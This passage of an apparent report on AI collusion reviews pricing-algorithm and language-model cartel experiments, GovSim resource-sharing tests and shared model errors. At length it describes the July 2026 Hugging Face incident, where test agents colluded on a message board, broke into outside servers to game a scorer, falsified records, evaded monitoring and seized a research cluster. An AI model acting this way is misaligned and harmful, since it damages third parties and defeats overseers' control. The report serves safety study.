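To check whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price in response by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs without memory, which couldn't respond to a price cut, earned little more than competitive profit.

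Adding firms weakened the effect but did not end it. The average was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

Each pricing program was a table of 3,375 numbers with no concept of a rival or a deal, so an arrangement that harms outsiders can arise without anyone understanding it. The programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle in a typical setting, whereas superintelligences could work out the same strategy by reasoning. The experiment may also understate the danger because firms need customers and so have no reason to charge more than the monopoly price. Superintelligences that needed nothing from people would have no similar reason to limit the harm they cause.

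### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations did not announce when they began using it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices, such as how often it changed them. Most of these changes came around 2017.

Stations that adopted the software might have differed from the others in ways that also affected their profits. To account for this, the economists used adoption decisions by brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A headquarters decides for many stations, so its decision is less likely to reflect conditions at any one of them.

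An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors found that adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version of the study, which found that margins in markets with three stations rose only if all three adopted it.

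If the software had only been better at predicting demand, a station with no competitors should have benefited too. The pattern fits weaker competition much better, although the economists could not see how the software set prices. The study is the best evidence that the effect occurs outside simulations. But people chose to install this software and could remove it, which might not be true of superintelligences.

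### Language models that avoid price wars

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in nearly the same market. Each copy could see the prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or the fact that the competitor was a machine.

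Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit led to profits close to the monopoly level. Instructions mentioning that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Telling the model to prefer early profits to later ones barely changed the average price, which fell from 1.689 to 1.685.

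In their notes, the models often warned against starting a price war. To test whether such warnings affected prices, the researchers went back to an early round, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the simulation again. The model then set substantially higher prices.

GPT-4 refused when a user directly asked it for help forming a cartel, calling the practice illegal and unethical, but it still kept prices high when nobody mentioned a cartel. A harm-averse system could behave similarly, because the higher prices customers pay are a side effect of avoiding a price war.

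Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79. Average profit was 27.19, which is 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level (22.29) to the monopoly level (33.75). GPT-5.2 also kept prices high, but it made less profit than GPT-4 had with the same instructions. It is hard to infer a trend from two models, let alone to extend one to superintelligence.

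### What makes high prices collapse

Two identical sellers are an easy case for collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told patient agents to care about long-term profit and short-sighted agents to care only about the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
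|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller patient agent | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and information weakened the arrangement, but a difference in ability did not. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. Superintelligences might likewise differ in strength and still find it easy to cooperate. The fall in prices with five sellers is more encouraging, but these agents could communicate only through their prices, while five superintelligences could negotiate directly.

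What an agent can see also affects its behavior. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a tougher market, in which every customer buys from the cheaper seller. Most of the simple learning programs it tested settled close to the competitive price, so the result from Calvano and colleagues does not extend to every market and method of learning.

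Even in this market, language models kept prices high when they saw a full record of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. When they saw only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell to near the lowest level available. Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a market with less similar products. The two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the competitor's prices and replacing the full record with a summary.

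In one run, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price after making a sale and lowered it after making none. From the third round, the model matched the program's price exactly. The two then split the customers, so the program made a sale each round and kept raising its price. Both reached the highest permitted price in round 21. A capable system can draw a much simpler one into an arrangement that the simpler one cannot represent.

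The language model could still lose to undercutting. Another learning program kept its price one or two steps below the model's and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 rounds. The model stopped charging its high price after about 200 rounds.

Companies and regulators can apply these findings by limiting the information that pricing agents share. Like Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion, this approach works only while people decide what each system can see.

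### Price deals in a simulated vending business

Newer models have made explicit deals. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run competing vending machines in a simulation and try to finish with as much money as possible. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in this test. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that a later model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

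In a test from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

If the three had split the customers equally at $2.15, each would have made 65 cents a bottle on a third of the bottles. If Sol charged a cent less and drew all the customers, it would make 64 cents on every bottle, nearly three times as much in total, until the others noticed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5, not Sol, had the highest average balance over the whole test, at $11,182.

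Sol's behaviour shows that being able to negotiate a deal does not guarantee that the deal will last, at least among systems that cannot inspect one another's programs. But the models may have treated the simulated business as a game in which bluffing is acceptable, so the test is weak evidence of how they would behave with more at stake.

### Sharing a fish stock

Customers benefited when Sol broke its deal, but people can also be worse off when agents fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together, like two drivers who both swerve to the same side. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense.

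High prices are an example of collusion, and so is a settlement between superintelligences that leaves people out. Overuse of a shared resource, as in the earlier example of waste heat, is usually a result of conflict. Making it easier for agents to cooperate could therefore help people by reducing overuse, but harm them by making collusion easier.

GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tests the second situation. Five agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. Each agent runs on its own copy of the same language model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Every agent has the goal of taking as much as it can, but it also needs the resource to last.

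In the fishing version, the lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. The five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely, since the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If they take 12 each, only 40 tonnes remain, which grow to 80. After a second catch of 60 tonnes, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents empty the lake. The same would happen if one agent took 20 tonnes a month while the others took 10 each.

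Most of the models failed to preserve the resource. Only the largest and most capable ever succeeded, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Being identical was not enough to make the agents cooperate. Communication made a large difference, because between catches the agents could discuss limits and question anyone who had taken too much. When the researchers added a newcomer interested only in its own catch, the shares became more unequal and cooperation sometimes collapsed.

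The agents may have failed partly because they did not foresee the results of their actions. In one variation, each agent's instructions included how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink, which made the agents significantly better at preserving it. A superintelligence would not need such a reminder, so several superintelligences might do much better than these models. But foresight does not remove the temptation to take more while others hold back.

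The 54 per cent figure describes models from 2024 and is a poor guide to those of 2026. Researchers have since studied rules and institutions among language model agents, including punishment, reputation and elected leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026) uses GovSim to study whether agents can govern themselves. If such institutions work in simulations, it will be easier to believe that superintelligences could manage a shared resource.

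Even perfect results in GovSim would reassure people only a little, because the agents there depend on the fish, whereas machines do not depend on clean air or farmland. For a closer test, researchers would have to give the agents a resource that only someone outside the group needed. The pricing experiments come closer, because the agents' goals did not include the customers' losses.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

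Several AI systems might protect people by checking one another's work, but this is much less effective if they make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both answered a test question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

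Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead even unrelated minds. But models trained on similar data with similar methods also tend to share blind spots, and copies of one model share nearly everything. The study found strong agreement even between models with different designs from different companies.

Suppose three systems check a design for a fault that would harm people, and each misses 10 per cent of such faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 1 fault in 1,000. If half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three will miss about 50 in 1,000. Adding seven more systems with the same blind spot would hardly help, and might make matters worse, because people would probably trust a design more if ten systems had approved it.

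These figures cover only wrong answers to test questions, and two systems can make the same factual mistakes but have different goals. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, the same kind of model could also behave quite differently when it received different information. Shared errors are therefore a stronger reason to worry about oversight than to expect a group of superintelligences to act as one.

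Superintelligences would make far fewer mistakes than today's models. But in the study that Gradient Institute describes, the larger and more accurate models were also the most likely to make the same mistakes as each other. If that pattern continued, the mistakes that remained would be the ones other superintelligences were least likely to catch.

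## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: damage by agents pursuing a test score

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set to measure how well its models could hack. Nobody told them to attack another company, and investigators found no sign that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models. The agents were far weaker than superintelligences, but the harm they did was real, unlike the harm in a simulated market or fishing lake.

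### How separate tests became one project

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", and the instructions forbid getting it any other way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone without internet access. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to see everything the models could do.

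The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths from an AI takeover appear earlier in this report. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

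ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved in the permitted way. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they shared. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

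The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

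### What the agents were looking for

The agents didn't need the flags, because they had already worked out how to produce them without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

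The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test never made the check the agents expected. They could have passed by handing in the flags they already had, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

METR judged that understanding the scorer was the main motive. Part of its evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol read the reasoning each agent had written before acting and labelled the agent's reasons for joining, and most agents had several.

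| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol classed the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. These motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt to see how the scorer had judged it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on solutions, describing attempts to look them up online as a primary driver of the incident, but on either account the agents wanted a passing score.

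The table is weaker evidence than its exact numbers make it seem. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the 100 agents were not a random sample. Sol, the model that did the labelling, was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

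A model's written reasoning may also not match what drives its behaviour. The reasoning in this case is probably more candid than usual, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on what they write in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence of agents trying to disguise theirs. However, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent did falsify parts of it, in what appear to have been small trials. They wrote that they meant to deceive the scorer, and only rarely wrote about deceiving people.

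The agents' actions fit what they wrote. By 10 July most of the messages on the board were about ways to trick the scorer. The customer datasets they opened at Hugging Face were the ones that looked relevant to the tests. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software under test, and it seems to have lost interest when others found no connection. A group that wanted to hurt the company would have had little reason to stop there. So there is good evidence that the agents were not trying to do damage, but weaker evidence about exactly what each of them hoped to find.

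### Whether crossing a known boundary counts as meaning no harm

A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also suggested in July that the models might not have seen their work as cheating. METR's later findings contradict that suggestion. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that had concluded it was allowed. One agent gave its reasons for going ahead as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

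The agents did not wish to cause harm, but they did intend the intrusion, which was their means of getting information rather than a side effect. Similarly, a student who breaks into a school office to read the marking scheme acts deliberately, even if they wish nobody harm. British law makes the same distinction for computers, where unauthorised access is an offence even if the intruder damages nothing.

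Whether a harm-averse system could have done the same depends on the definition of harm. If breaking into a company's systems counts as harm, the agents used harm as a means and were not harm-averse. If only destruction counts, they could have been harm-averse, because the work of investigating and repairing the breach was a side effect. A harm-averse system would be much less safe under this narrower definition, because it could steal secrets and deceive people as long as it destroyed nothing.

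Most of the agents behaved like indifferent systems. They often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined hoping that something useful would turn up. They would have given up very little by staying out, yet over 90 per cent of the agents already established on the board joined. None of them warned a human. METR found between three and six that considered it, and some of those wrote that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. Agents that had got onto the internet could probably have found a way to send a warning, but they didn't look for one.

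Some behaviour looks more like slight care. One agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, though it continued the attack. Another wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset and asked the board first. It obeyed when a different agent vetoed the email as a form of manipulation. These agents gave other people's interests enough weight to give up an email, but not the attack.

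A few agents refused altogether. OpenAI quotes some that called the activity unethical and left, and mentions others that acted to stop the transfer of private data. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so training can't explain why some left and others stayed. The difference probably came from what each had read and done. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If so, the agents resembled an indifferent system in one setting and might have resembled a safer one in another, and none of the three types describes the model itself.

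### What the group could do that one agent could not

The large number of agents made a rare discovery almost certain. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is more than 99.99 per cent. One success was enough, because every agent that found the board could use it. The attack spread in the same way. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another repeated it and posted the method, and hundreds stopped their other work to join.

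What each agent learned also stayed on the board after its run ended. This allowed experiments that a lone agent could never have done. An agent can't normally observe how the scorer treats its answer, because its run is over by then. Agents near the end of their runs agreed on the board to set up ways of sending information to the others after submitting their work. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks. One that had plenty of time left hesitated, but agreed after the others urged it to go ahead.

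In the earlier examples of free riding, each caring system preferred that another bear the burden of protecting people. METR did not notice any free riding among these agents. They may have been generous because many had little to lose, since their tasks were impossible or they believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together in some settings, and one of its researchers thought this might explain why agents accepted requests from strangers on the board.

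Agents also took permission from one another. One agent had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused before running a program on Hugging Face's machines. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, though neither had the authority to give it. A lone agent with the same doubts might have stopped, because no other agent would have been there to settle them.

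The agents that refused could not protect Hugging Face, because the rest carried on. This is the same problem as with waste heat, where one system's restraint achieves little.

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It is less sure how much the cooperation helped, because the agents never found a general way to beat the scorer in the period METR studied. They also got in one another's way, overwrote one another's work and sometimes ignored requests to stop. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages so others could check who wrote them.

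The agents that cooperated in the attack were nearly identical and had compatible goals, which is where Drexler expected collusion to be easiest, so the attack doesn't show that rivals with different goals would combine as readily. But it supports the earlier doubt about counting ten similar systems as ten separate chances of protection, because shared training seems to have given these agents the same fault as well as the same blind spots.

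### How common such behaviour is

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 per cent) included unsanctioned actions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI described an incident involving the institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so the behaviour may not be limited to OpenAI's models.

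The attack on Hugging Face may have involved less than 8 per cent of the agents, so a rate that low is little reassurance. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the main board were 6 per cent of them. As far as anyone can tell, most of the others never found the board, and they might have joined if they had. A test that runs agents separately can measure how often one of them leaves its permitted scope, but not how many others will follow once they are in contact.

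### How the attack ended

People stopped the agents late and only in part. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large number of agents, including all those that METR had identified as leading the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but does not know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, and by then agents had gone on to gain full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

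Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings before the attack and failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents taking ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop. The company already had a system that monitors agents' reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But by then it had used lessons from the attack to make the monitoring better at spotting such behaviour, so the earlier version might have missed more.

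OpenAI could switch these agents off once it knew about them, and they had left tens of thousands of readable messages behind. A superintelligence would probably be harder to switch off and leave less readable evidence. The agents' mistake about the scorer also shows how limited they were. More capable systems would have been less likely to attack Hugging Face when they had nothing to gain, but they might have done so when it helped them.

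### Official inquiries

In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these cases public. As IBTimes UK points out, the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

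The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack a foreseeable result of a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, competition contributed to the harm through the developer's choices, even though the agents were cooperating. According to SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*, OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

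The lawsuit also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. In July, the agents on the main board had exchanged more than a thousand messages in only three hours.
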